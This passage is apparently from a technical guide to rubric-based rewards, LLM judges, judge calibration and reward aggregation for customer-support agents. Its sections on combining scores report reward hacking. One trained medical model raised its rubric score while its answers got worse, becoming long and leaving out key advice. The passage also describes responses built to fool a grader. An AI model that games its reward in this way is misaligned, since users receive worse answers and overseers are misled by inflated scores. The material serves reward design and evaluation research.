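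Some faults may be serious enough to void all other credit. Chen and colleagues mention Rubicon, a library of more than 10,000 criteria that includes such vetoes. With a veto on refund promises, Reply B would score 0 instead of 0.36, because passing on the lock would no longer make up for the promise. But a veto also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly detected a promise in Reply A, that reply would lose 0.84 instead of 0.20. And if all eight replies promised a refund, they would all score 0, and the model would learn nothing from the one that explained the hold.

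Stoianov and colleagues chose a milder penalty than a veto for the bank's agent. Breaking one mandatory rule reduces the reward by 30%, and no combination of violations reduces it by more than 60%. A veto is safer when a violation is rare in the model's replies and easy to detect.

### Criteria from experts, models and complaints

Experts can write criteria using knowledge that isn't in any document, but their time is expensive. According to a survey by Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote the 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, or about 185 per physician. The survey also reports that on 1,147 difficult comparisons, replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones raised judges' accuracy by an average of 27%. The model-written rubrics emphasized features like format and length and missed unstated requirements, such as whether the advice was feasible.

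This seems to conflict with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that model-written rubrics worked as well as physicians' ones. One likely reason for the difference is that their model worked from a reference answer. A rubric written without good source material can be worse than none. In another result from the survey, naively generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 55.6% to 42.9%.

Gao and colleagues generated OlaMind's rubrics from the company's service rules and several reference answers to the same customer message. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a commercial model wrote the answers, which varied in quality. A generator compared the answers and wrote 8 to 16 criteria, weighted from 1 to 5 for good behavior and −1 or −2 for faults. The researchers then used rejection sampling to choose among the resulting sets of criteria. During training, a judge read the reply and the criteria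 and gave a single score from 1 to 5, as in implicit aggregation.

Comparing answers helps the generator find faults that the service rules don't mention. In one example, a customer asks how many accounts one ID card can verify. Two of the five reference answers add something the customer didn't ask for: one describes sub-accounts for businesses, and the other begs for a good rating. The generated rubric gives credit for leaving out both.

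The same rubric shows why someone should check the weights. Its positive criteria add up to 24 points: 9 for accuracy and completeness, 10 for brevity and staying on topic (spread over three overlapping criteria), and 5 for a friendly manner. Under the standard formula, a reply that is short, friendly and on topic but wrong could get most of the credit.

Removing the rubric reward from OlaMind's training lowered the finished model's overall benchmark score from 83.6 to 81.9. Its tool-use score fell from 4.11 to 3.90 out of 5, and its rate of risky statements rose from 8.7% to 10.0%. The hallucination rate hardly changed. These modest differences don't show how a rubric would perform alone, because OlaMind's other rewards were still used.

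Stoianov and colleagues instead started with support-quality assessors, who reviewed 674 of the bank agent's answers and described the problems in their own words. A language model and the researchers sorted the comments by type of error, leaving out matters of taste such as greetings. This produced 14 yes-or-no checks, which the team ran on the agent's replies and on human operators' replies to the same conversations.

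They kept a check only if it flagged more than 5% of the agent's replies and the 95% confidence interval for the agent's rate was entirely above the interval for the operators' rate. Suppose a check flagged 8% of 674 agent replies, with an interval of about 6% to 10%. If it flagged 3% of 674 operator replies (1.7% to 4.3%), they would keep it. If it flagged 6% (4.2% to 7.8%), they would drop it because the intervals overlap.

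The team kept ten checks. Three cover mandatory rules, required lookups of customer records and the disclosure of bonus information. Four concern how the agent explains the customer's bonus and the next step, and three catch misleading detail or poor delivery of bad news. The team set each check's weight by hand, between 0.1 and 0.5, based partly on how often the check flagged replies and how well it matched human judgments of whether a reply was acceptable.

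Before this, a judge had given each reply a single score for following the rules. Replacing that score with the ten checks and a penalty for failing to address the customer's need had a large effect:

| | Single rule score | Ten checks and need penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers flagged | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Outcomes that met the customer's need | 60.5% | 70.5% |
| Conversations answered in text | 78.2% | 89.3% |

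The need penalty may explain much of the improvement in the second row, but Stoianov and colleagues didn't test the checks one at a time.

Comparing the agent with operators is an easy way to remove rules that competent staff don't follow either. But it also drops errors that operators make just as often, and the 5% threshold drops rare errors, even harmful ones. Complaints cover only the mistakes the current model makes, so developers need a new review after training changes its behavior.

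Chen and colleagues classify the bank's checks as grounded in the model's behavior, and criteria from service rules as grounded in outside knowledge. A support team needs both. A practical approach is to have a model draft criteria from the service rules and several answers, have an expert correct them, and then add checks based on complaints. The expert's corrections are especially important if the team has no trustworthy reference answers.

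### Good replies that the rubric doesn't anticipate

A detailed rubric can penalize a reply for solving the problem in an unexpected way. Suppose a third reply to the payroll customer said, "A colleague will help you sign in. If you need the held money by Friday, tell them that too." This deals with both possibilities but loses three points because it asks no question. Over many tickets, training would push the model to ask even when it doesn't need to.

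Better wording solves part of the problem. The criterion could read "finds out what the customer needs by Friday, or covers both possibilities". In general, criteria should describe what the customer learns or can do afterward, not the steps or phrases the author had in mind. Developers can also test a rubric on varied replies that experts have accepted. A criterion that often fails those replies is probably too narrow.

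It may also be easier to list errors than good answers. For example, there are many good ways to explain a hold, but calling it a second charge is always wrong. Chen and colleagues describe a method called Implicit Error Counting, which scores an answer by its mistakes. But counting only errors would favor replies that say very little, so a support rubric still needs to give some credit for helping the customer.

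Rewording a rubric can't make it capture qualities that nobody can list. On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks, the survey reports that rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.150 with the true quality ranking, while comparing answers in pairs reached 0.908. The gap may be smaller for support replies, which consist largely of facts and rules that a rubric can name. But rubrics are generally better at separating bad answers from acceptable ones than good from excellent. Implicit aggregation lets the judge give some credit for an unlisted strength, but it makes the score less transparent. When several replies meet every criterion, developers can have the judge compare them directly.

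## Choosing and calibrating the judge

Once developers have a rubric, they need a judge that applies it correctly. Its verdicts depend on what material it receives, how developers ask for a verdict, and how carefully they have compared it with human reviewers.

### What the judge should see

The material a judge needs depends on what it is checking. To decide whether a reply addresses the payroll customer's problem, it needs only the conversation and the reply. To detect a forbidden promise, it also needs the service rules. To check the facts, it needs the records and documents that the agent retrieved, and no others, so that it doesn't reward lucky guesses.

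Stoianov and colleagues gave the bank's judges different inputs for this reason:

| Judge | What it checks | What it sees |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination judge | Unsupported or distorted claims and broken service rules in text answers | Conversation, service rules, tool descriptions, the tool results the agent obtained, and the answer |
| Intent judge | Whether the outcome meets the customer's need | Conversation and outcome |
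| Compliance judge, from an earlier version of the reward | Broken service rules in the sampled answers | Conversation, service rules, customer records, retrieved material and all the sampled answers |

None of the three judges is given the operator's old reply, which may rely on information the agent never had. The hallucination judge uses the conversation to understand the request, but not as evidence. During development it sometimes treated the conversation as evidence, and the team had to correct this. A judge with that fault would accept "you were charged twice" because the payroll customer had said so.

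Hidden reference material helps a judge check whether an answer leaves something out. At the bank, the reference is the list of verified operator claims, and a judge uses it to score coverage. This works best when kept separate from fact-checking, because a judge that sees the reference while checking facts may accept a claim on the strength of its appearing there, even if the agent never looked it up.

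### Separate or joint verdicts

Separate verdicts on each criterion cost more than a joint score for the whole rubric, but they show which criteria the judge grades poorly. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on replies to users showing signs of psychosis and found that agreement with clinicians' consensus ranged from a kappa of 0.34 on one criterion to 0.97 on another. A support team could reasonably use separate verdicts for facts and service rules, and a joint score for qualities that depend on the whole reply, such as clarity.

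The judge can also grade each answer alone or compare several. Comparison makes small differences easier to see, but the better of two replies may still be unacceptable, for example because it promises a refund. The order of the answers can affect the verdict. In a test of answer style, Stoianov and colleagues showed the judge each pair in both orders and counted the two verdicts as separate votes, so a judge that always chose the first answer would produce a tie.

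During training, the bank's judge compares all the answers sampled for one conversation and scores each one. This suits GRPO, which uses only the differences between scores within a group. But each score depends on the other answers in the group, so developers can't use these scores to compare this month's model with last month's. The bank's benchmark judges grade one answer at a time to make that comparison possible.

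### Known biases and partial remedies

Judges may prefer the answer shown first, longer answers, or answers in the style of their own model family. They also tend to be lenient. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test on synthetic chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash's scores were on average 0.17 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. It recognized 70% of the replies labeled too short but only 14% of those labeled too long.

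In GRPO, a judge's leniency matters less than a preference for long replies. If the judge adds 0.17 to every reply's score, the group average rises by the same amount and training is unaffected. But adding 0.17 only to long replies trains the model to write longer ones.

Rao and Callison-Burch also tested two common remedies: shuffling the order of the answer options and showing the judge a few correctly graded examples. The table gives the share of verdicts that exactly matched the reference labels, and how many percentage points that share changed when they removed each remedy.

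| | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 nano | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both remedies | 60.4% | 51.0% | 19.4% |
| Without shuffling | −0.4 | −4.3 | +4.6 |
| Without examples | −0.6 | −2.7 | +2.1 |

They ran each configuration once, so some of these changes may be due to chance. But the choice of model mattered far more than either remedy, and neither remedy helped all three judges. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) describes how strong instructions to ignore presentation can also backfire by moving a judge toward abstaining.

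A panel of judges doesn't always do better than a single judge. In the psychosis study, the majority vote of three models agreed with the human consensus slightly less (kappa 0.74) than the best single model did (0.75). Rao and Callison-Burch's panel of three models matched the reference labels less often than Gemini did alone (57.1% against 60.4%).

A unanimous panel of judges is weak evidence that a verdict is right, because judges make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared judges using a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Average agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.70 between judges, and from 0.18 to 0.53 between judges and the reference labels. Judges agreed more with each other than with the labels in every condition listed. A split panel is still a useful sign that a person should check the verdict.

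Mistakes that language models share can also enter a judge's training data. Gao and colleagues trained a judge to detect hallucinations in customer-service replies. People verified the replies that an earlier version had flagged, but other language models checked those it had passed, and the researchers discarded cases where the models disagreed. If all the models missed a false statement, the reply containing it would therefore be used as a training example of a truthful reply. People could check a random sample of the passed replies to estimate how often this happens.

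### Calibrating against people

Developers have to calibrate the judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels on their own tickets and revising its instructions. They can't infer from published results how well their own judge will work. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found that agreement between judges and experts ranged from 66% to 96% across 13 studies.

They should start by collecting several human labels for each answer, because one person's grade is often unreliable. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), single grades on a five-level scale had a reliability of 0.571, where 1 is perfect, while the averages of several annotators' grades reached 0.802. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of $k$ grades, each with reliability $r$, shows how many annotators this takes:

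$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.571$, three annotators give 0.80 and five give 0.87, so the first few add the most.

Agreement between human graders also provides a realistic target for the judge. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) counts a judge as human-like if its average kappa with people is within one standard deviation of the human average of 0.801. If support experts reach a kappa of only 0.5 with each other on whether a reply is clear, developers shouldn't expect a judge to reach 0.8.

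Some low agreement comes from the labeling task itself. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* points out that raters often have to choose one rating when they consider several reasonable. An expert might find both 3 and 4 fair for a reply to the payroll customer, but if the expert must pick one, a judge that gives the other will appear wrong. Letting experts mark every rating they would accept avoids this.

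Next, developers set aside some labeled answers as a test set and use the rest to revise the judge's instructions. In Stoianov and colleagues' work on the intent judge, five people annotated each answer, and an answer counted as faulty if at least three identified the same kind of error. The team used 276 answers for development and held out 270 that came from other versions of the agent.

In each round, a language model read a sample of the judge's mistakes and the annotators' votes and comments, identified a recurring problem, and rewrote part of the judge's instructions. The team kept a revision only if it raised F1 across all 276 development answers, then refined the result by hand. One revision was an instruction to flag a repeated status explanation that ignored the customer's objection. Another was an instruction not to penalize an unanswered request for an operator if the transfer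 had already happened.

| | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development answers, original instructions | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Development answers, revised | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Held-out answers, original instructions | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Held-out answers, revised | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Most of the improvement carried over to the held-out answers, so it did not come only from fitting the new instructions to the development set. About a third of the judge's flags on the held-out answers were still false alarms.

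Developers then freeze the judge's model version, settings and instructions before testing it. If they revise the judge after seeing the test results, they need a new test set.

### What to report

*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) shows that for yes-or-no verdicts, the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews coefficient are all the same number, so reporting more than one of them adds no evidence. Kappa adds information because it falls below phi when the judge flags answers more or less often than people do.

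A judge's raw agreement with the labels can be much higher than its kappa, as with human annotators. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on a benchmark of chatbot answers. The best judge matched the labels 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51.

Kappa alone isn't enough either, as the bank's hallucination judge shows. Stoianov and colleagues developed it on 660 past answers, froze it and tested it on 1,025 others. At least three annotators reviewed each answer, and it counted as faulty if any of them flagged an error. The judge had a precision of 0.83, a recall of 0.74 and a kappa of 0.378, which imply approximately these counts:

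| | Judge flagged | Judge did not flag |
|---|---|---|
| At least one annotator flagged | 523 | 184 |
| No annotator flagged | 107 | 211 |

The judge and the annotators agreed on 72% of the answers, compared with 54% expected by chance. The judge missed 184 errors and raised 107 false alarms. Accuracy, F1 and kappa would be the same if those two counts were swapped, so Rao and Callison-Burch recommend publishing all four counts in the confusion matrix, or at least precision and recall.

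They also recommend stating how the analysis treats abstentions. In their example of 100 verdicts, accuracy is 71% if the developer drops the cases that either side could not assess, 70% if those cases count as "not met", and 60% if they form a third category. With several criteria, the result also depends on how the developer averages. If a common criterion has a kappa of 0.9 and a rare one has 0.2, pooling all the verdicts gives about 0.85, while averaging the two kappas gives 0.55. The developer should calculate margins of error with each reply as one unit, because errors on the same reply tend to occur together.

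### Why the bank's judge and annotators disagreed

A kappa of 0.378 is low, but the judge and the annotators were not doing quite the same task. The annotators assessed whether the customer had received a good consultation and could consult full customer records, while the judge assessed whether the agent's own evidence supported the answer. Stoianov and colleagues reviewed all 291 disagreements by hand:

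| Cause | Answers |
|---|---|
| The judge correctly flagged missing information that annotators had overlooked | 40 |
| The judge flagged an unsupported addition that was harmless by the annotators' standard | 67 |
| Annotators flagged a currency symbol that their own screen had garbled | 70 |
| The judge missed a real error | 103 |
| Other | 11 |

They then corrected the human labels for the 40 omissions and the 70 display faults. This raised kappa from 0.378 to 0.619 without changing the judge's verdicts. Precision would rise to about 0.89 and recall to about 0.83, based on the counts above.

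The display fault also caused accidental agreement on another 69 answers. Annotators had flagged a garbled symbol, while the judge had flagged a real breach of the rules. Both had marked the answer as faulty, so these cases counted as successes in the original figures.

The corrections are credible because the team could check the garbled symbols against the agent's original text and the omissions against written rules. But this kind of audit can easily make a judge look too good. With yes-or-no labels, changing the human label in a disagreement always creates an agreement, so reviewing only disagreements can raise kappa but never lower it.

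The audit covered 124 answers that both the judge and the annotators had flagged, but none of the roughly 211 that both had passed. The annotators had overlooked at least 40 omissions, so they may have overlooked others that the judge also missed. If 10% of those 211 answers contained such an omission, the corrected kappa would fall from 0.62 to about 0.57.

The audit may also excuse too many of the judge's flags. The 40 omissions and 67 harmless additions account for nearly all the answers that only the judge had flagged, so the audit found almost no clear false alarms. This may be right under the judge's instructions, but a support manager who doesn't mind harmless additions would still consider those 67 flags false alarms. Stoianov and colleagues left the labels on those 67 answers unchanged when they calculated the corrected kappa.

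Developers can guard against these risks by auditing a random sample of agreements as well as the disagreements, and by hiding from reviewers which verdict came from the judge. They should also publish both kappas, as Stoianov and colleagues did. The best check is to fix the annotation screen, clarify the instructions and collect new labels, because then nobody can choose which old labels to correct.

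### Calibration results don't transfer automatically

A judge's error rates depend on the answers it grades. The hallucination judge flagged about 61% of the 1,025 test answers but only 8.6% of the final agent's text answers on the main benchmark. Even with the corrected labels, it wrongly flagged about 19% of the acceptable answers in the calibration test. At that rate, it would have flagged about 19% of the final agent's answers even if all of them had been acceptable, which is more than twice the share it did flag. The calibration figures therefore can't be used to convert the 8.6% into a true error rate. People would have to label a sample of the final agent's answers to estimate that rate.

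The rate also depends on which model serves as the judge. Stoianov and colleagues had four models grade the same text answers from two versions of the agent, using the same instructions and inputs:

| Share of answers flagged | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.6% | 14.5% | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| After GRPO | 8.6% | 9.5% | 1.5% | 1.7% |

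All four judges ranked the GRPO version higher, each by a statistically significant margin. A preference for the judge's own style is unlikely to explain this, because GPT-5.5 was the teacher for the version it ranked lower. But the share of answers flagged differed so much between judges that a fixed limit would be meaningless unless the judge was specified. If a company deployed only agents with fewer than 5% of answers flagged, both versions would fail with GPT-5.5 as the judge and pass with Kimi K3.

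The test covered only two versions, and the gap between them was fairly large. Judges may disagree on closer comparisons. When Rao and Callison-Burch used two judges to rank three research assistants, both put the same one first, but its lead over the second was statistically significant under only one judge.

### Choosing a system with a few human audits

Companies often use a judge to choose between systems, such as two versions of a support agent. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, prove that judge scores alone can't guarantee the right choice if the judge's bias may differ between systems. A system's true average quality is its average judge score plus the average human correction:

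$$\mathbb{E}[Y] = \mathbb{E}[F] + \mathbb{E}[Y - F]$$

Here $F$ is the judge's score for a reply and $Y$ is the score a human auditor would give it. More judge scores make the estimate of the first term more precise but don't help estimate the second. Suppose the judge gives a warm, wordy agent 0.82 and a terse one 0.78. The warm agent could be better, or the judge could be overrating its style, and the scores would be the same in either case.

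The remedy is to have people audit some replies. It makes sense to audit doubtful cases more often, but a plain average of the audited scores would then be misleading because doubtful cases are overrepresented. Ao and colleagues correct for this by dividing each human correction by the chance that the reply had of being audited:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{A_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - F_i)$$

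In this formula, $n$ is the number of replies, $A_i$ is 1 if a person audited reply $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that reply $i$ is audited. An audited reply that had a 5% chance of being chosen counts 20 times, since it represents itself and 19 similar replies that nobody audited.

Suppose the warm agent has answered 1,000 tickets:

| | Judge confident | Judge doubtful |
|---|---|---|
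| Replies | 800 | 200 |
| Average judge score | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Chance of audit | 5% | 50% |
| Replies audited | 40 | 100 |
| Average human correction | −0.05 | −0.20 |
| Weight of each correction | 20 | 2 |

The average judge score is 0.82. The weighted corrections add up to 40 × 20 × (−0.05) + 100 × 2 × (−0.20) = −80. Dividing by 1,000 replies gives −0.08, so the corrected estimate is 0.74. A plain average of the 140 human scores would give 0.46, because most of the audited replies were doubtful.

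If the terse agent's corrected score is 0.77, it leads, although the judge's uncorrected scores favored the warm agent. But if individual corrections typically vary by about 0.2, the margin of error on the warm agent's score is roughly 0.05, so the company needs more audits before it chooses. Ao and colleagues' algorithm automates this by evaluating the leading system and its closest challenger until their confidence intervals no longer overlap. The intervals stay valid no matter when the test stops.

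The formula works only if the company records each reply's chance of an audit when it decides whether to audit, and if every reply has some chance of being audited. Audits are most useful where the judge's errors vary most. The ideal chance of an audit is proportional to the square root of the average squared correction. If that average is five times as large for one kind of ticket as for another, the company should audit the first kind about 2.2 times as often. In simulations, allocating audits this way cost about half as much as giving every reply the same chance of an audit.

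### How well selective audits worked

Ao and colleagues tested the method on real support tickets, using it to choose among three combinations of model and prompt for assigning priorities. It chose the best combination in all 40 trials while auditing about 10% of the cases.

This was an easy test. The three combinations were about equally accurate, at roughly 0.85 on a scale that gave partial credit for near misses. The winner led because the final score subtracted a penalty for long outputs, and a program could have measured length without any audits. The judge also saw each ticket's correct priority, which it would not have for new tickets. The human audits were the priority labels already in the dataset. The result shows that the algorithm can find a clear winner with few audits, but not that it can correct a judge's misreading of support replies.

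The algorithm did less well on harder comparisons. In a test with six chatbots, it identified the best one in only 32% of 40 trials. Accuracy rose from 20% when about 5% of cases were audited to 45% when about half were. The confidence intervals still overlapped in every trial after the 200 steps allowed, so the algorithm had not confirmed any of its choices. Another test compared designs that combined a model, a prompt and a way of ordering the ticket queue. The best designs led the next group by only about 0.015, and the algorithm chose one of the best in 75% of trials with the fewest audits and 85% with the most.

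The method also assumes the human score is correct. If the bank had used it with the faulty annotation screen, auditors would have marked down answers for garbled currency symbols, and the correction would have unfairly lowered the score of whichever agent quoted bonus amounts more often.

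## Combining checks and judgments into one reward

Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each output, but grading the payroll ticket produces several scores. They come from exact checks on the category and route, a graded check on the priority, and judges' verdicts on the reply. How developers combine these scores determines which mistakes a model can offset by doing well on other parts of the output.

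### Scoring near misses on priority

A category or route either matches the record or doesn't, so a score of 1 or 0 is enough. Priority levels are ordered, so some errors are worse than others. Ao and colleagues used five levels: critical, high, medium, low and very low. An exact match scored 100 points, and answers one, two, three and four levels away scored 80, 50, 20 and 0.

This scale ignores the direction of an error. The instructions for their judge added an adjustment of up to 10 points for urgent tickets, with a bonus for rating them too high and a penalty for rating them too low. With the full adjustment, the scores for a ticket whose true priority is "high" are:

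| Model's answer | Distance only | Distance and direction |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 80 | 90 |
| High | 100 | 100 |
| Medium | 80 | 70 |
| Low | 50 | 40 |
| Very low | 20 | 10 |

Ao and colleagues used these scores to compare systems, not to train one, and a program calculated the verified scores from distance alone. Developers who want to train on such a scale should have the program account for direction too. Direction depends only on the two labels, so having a judge assess it would add no information and could make the scores inconsistent.

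The direction of an error matters more in training because partial credit rewards middle answers. Suppose a model thinks a ticket is equally likely to be critical or low. By distance alone, answering "critical" earns 60 points on average, while "high" and "medium" each earn 65, even though both are certainly wrong. With a 10-point penalty for rating a ticket too low, all three earn 60, and a larger penalty would make "critical" the best of the three. Developers should also calculate what a constant answer earns. If the five levels are equally common, a model that always answers "medium" scores 72 by distance alone.

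### Which checks belong in code

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RLR³, the system that sends some criteria to a program and others to a judge. Its rule is that a program should check a value taken from the response. For the payroll reply, a language model could extract the day the hold lapses, and a program could compare it with "Sunday". The extracting model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it. If developers instead asked that model whether the reply explains the hold well and had a program check for "yes", they would still be relying on a judge's opinion.

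By this rule, code should check the payroll ticket's category, route and priority, the output format, whether the agent opened the account records, and any dates or amounts in the reply. A judge should decide whether the explanation is clear and whether a sentence effectively promises a refund.

Yu and colleagues tested the division on answers to questions about images, using 1,000 responses they had deliberately made faulty. Their grader wrongly credited 11.5% of the responses that never stated a final answer and 18.0% of those designed to fool it. These rates rose to 15.1% and 21.2% without the program, and to 15.7% and 22.4% when the extracting model could see the correct values. Every version was about 95% accurate on ordinary responses, so a test using only those would have missed the difference.

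### Adding, multiplying and capping

Suppose one output for the payroll ticket has perfect labels, but its reply scores only 0.3 because it promises a refund. A second output has the wrong category, the right route and a priority one level off, so its labels average 0.6. Its reply also scores 0.6.

| Way of combining | Perfect labels, bad reply | Fair labels, fair reply |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.65 | 0.60 |
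| Product | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Average, limited to 0.4 if the reply breaks a service rule | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Averaging the scores lets correct answers on easy labels make up for a bad reply. Multiplying them prevents this, but a zero on any part makes the whole reward zero. If developers multiplied by the category score and the recorded category was wrong, even an excellent output would get zero. A cap lowers the reward only for failures that the developers specify, but capped outputs that would have scored above the limit all get the same reward.

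Training on a weighted sum of rubric criteria can make a model's answers worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports on a small model, Qwen3-4B, trained this way on medical questions. Its HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria like those in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate physician-written criteria for whether the answer makes the right decision for the patient. In response to "My baby has a fever", the model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for that case.

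The researchers could see the cause in the reward before any training. Editing the untrained model's answers to mention an extra item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore raise its reward by dropping the advice and adding a medical term.

They then grouped the criteria, giving credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. If a reply meets each criterion independently with probability $p_i$, the gain from improving one criterion in group $k$ is

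$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell}\prod_{j \neq i} p_j,$$

where $W_k$ is the group's total weight and the product covers the group's other criteria. Suppose a payroll model identifies the hold 20% of the time and gives the date 90% of the time. If these two criteria form a group, the reward for improving the date is proportional to 0.2 and the reward for identifying the hold more often is proportional to 0.9. Training therefore concentrates on the harder criterion. But if a group has three criteria that the model meets only 10% of the time, about one reply in 1,000 earns credit, and eight sampled replies will almost always tie at zero.

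Grouping the medical criteria without rewording them recovered a third of the lost score on the physician criteria. Having the judge score the whole unchanged list at once recovered nearly 40%. The full method, which also rewrites each group and adds a fault that voids the group, scored 36.8 on the physician criteria and 35.0 on the others. Both scores are higher than the weighted sum's, but the physician score is still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

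*FACES* (2026), a study of emotional support conversations, compared several ways of combining scores but did not train a model with each one. Of the replies that a weighted sum ranked in the top quarter, 2.4% had a critical failure. The rate was zero with a geometric mean or with a gate, which withholds credit when an essential score is too low. Yu and colleagues use a strict gate, under which a response earns nothing if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.

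Changing the formula that combines the scores doesn't fix a bad score, though. In *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), a test that rewarded correct and brief answers ended in collapse whether the researchers added the two scores or used the lower one.

### Credit that depends on another criterion

As noted earlier, a judge could wrongly award the payroll rubric's three points for the date to "your refund will arrive on Sunday", which never identifies the hold. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, call this false credit. They link each criterion to its preconditions and reduce its score when a precondition is doubtful:

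$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{Pa}(i)} \big(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the judge's score for the criterion, $\text{Pa}(i)$ is the set of its preconditions, and $\hat q_j$ is the adjusted score of precondition $j$. The factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit the criterion keeps if the precondition fails. It is 0.6 for a weak precondition, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the criterion doesn't apply unless the precondition is met.

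Suppose the judge gives the refund reply 0.9 for the date and 0.1 for identifying the hold, which is a strong precondition for the date. The date score becomes 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25, so the reply earns 0.76 points. A plain sum would give it 2.7 points, and a hard gate would give it none. If the judge gave the hold 0.45 instead, the reply would earn 1.5 points, while a gate set at 0.5 would still give it none.

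Lv and colleagues trained two small models with each method and tested them on medical, writing and legal tasks:

| | Plain sum | Hard gate | Gradual discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Average score, Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

The hard gate did worse than no gate. In cases that people had labeled, it preserved 23% of the legitimate credit, compared with 65% for the gradual discount. This seems to conflict with the finding that grouping medical criteria helped. The reason may be that the medical judge gave one verdict on each group as a whole, while the gate combined separate verdicts, so an error on one precondition could erase several correct scores.

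Support teams can get much of this benefit by writing each precondition into the criterion itself and keeping the plain sum. When Lv and colleagues did this, the average across both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for the gradual discount.

### Normalizing each score separately

Criteria with equal weights can still influence the reward unequally. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge may be right about every criterion but score good and bad replies further apart on some criteria than on others. The criteria with larger gaps then count for more. Converting the scores to yes or no removes this difference but produces many ties.

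GRPO adds another distortion if developers sum the scores and then divide by the group's standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two replies and two yes-or-no rewards. Standard GRPO gives the replies normalized scores of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the better reply beats the other by one reward or by two. The paper's method normalizes each reward before adding them, so a reply that wins on both gets +1.41. In the paper's tests on tool use, mathematics and code, this method worked better than standard GRPO, with accuracy gains of up to 6.3% on AIME.

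Normalizing each score separately can also magnify trivial differences. If eight replies have clarity scores between 0.80 and 0.82, normalization stretches that gap to the same scale as a large difference in factual accuracy. Developers can apply weights after normalizing, but the same experiments showed that training may still favor an easy reward over a more heavily weighted hard one. Making the easy reward conditional on the hard one worked better. For support replies, developers could reward brevity only when factual precision is above a threshold.

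For Capital One's rule-checking model, Kazemi Rad and colleagues separately normalized the rewards for format, correct verdicts and the decision whether to reason. Output that a program can't parse gets a fixed penalty. When the model reasons, they also sample its verdict without reasoning. The reward for a correct verdict is 1.5 if reasoning fixed an error, but only 0.8 if the case was easy and the model would have been right anyway. If reasoning made a correct verdict wrong, the penalty is 1.25. A triage team could use the same comparison to discourage long reasoning about tickets whose route is obvious.

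### The bank's reward, term by term

Stoianov and colleagues combined adding, multiplying and capping in the final reward for the bank's agent:

$$R = \min\big(1,\; p\,(0.3+0.7c) + 0.2\,pq\big)\times\big(0.4+0.6(1-v)\big)\times w$$

- **Precision, $p$**, is the share of the reply's factual claims that the evidence the agent retrieved supports.
- **Coverage, $c$**, is the share of the operator's verified claims that the reply conveys. It can't exceed the degree to which the reply meets the customer's need, as a judge scores it, except in the honest refusals described earlier. If the operator's reply has no verified claims, the judge's score takes the place of coverage.
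- **Retrieval, $q$**, is the share of the relevant knowledge-base sections that the agent opened, or zero if it needed none. Because the formula multiplies $q$ by $p$, finding the right section earns little if the reply then misstates it.
- **Violation severity, $v$**, runs from 0 to 1. It adds the weights of the failed checks among the ten that came from assessors' complaints, and usually up to 0.15 for missing the customer's need.
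- **The trajectory factor, $w$**, starts at 1. It halves if a single model call exceeds 5,000 tokens, if the output contains a long run of blank space, or if the agent ends without submitting its result properly. If the whole run uses $T$ tokens and $T$ is above 5,000, the formula also multiplies $w$ by $(5000/T)^2$, so a run of 10,000 tokens keeps at most a quarter of its reward.

An earlier version used the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, $2pc/(p+c)$, instead of $p(0.3+0.7c)$. Two replies to a customer whose bonus is late show the difference. Reply A makes only supported claims and breaks no rules, but conveys half of what the operator said ($p=1$, $c=0.5$, $v=0$). Reply B conveys everything, but 30% of its claims lack support and it breaks a mandatory rule by revealing another customer's bonus ($p=0.7$, $c=1$, $v=0.5$). In both cases, the agent opened every relevant section ($q=1$),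 and $w=1$.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, no rule penalty | 0.67 + 0.20 = 0.87 | 0.82 + 0.14 = 0.96 |
| Harmonic mean with rule penalty | 0.87 × 1 = 0.87 | 0.96 × 0.7 = 0.67 |
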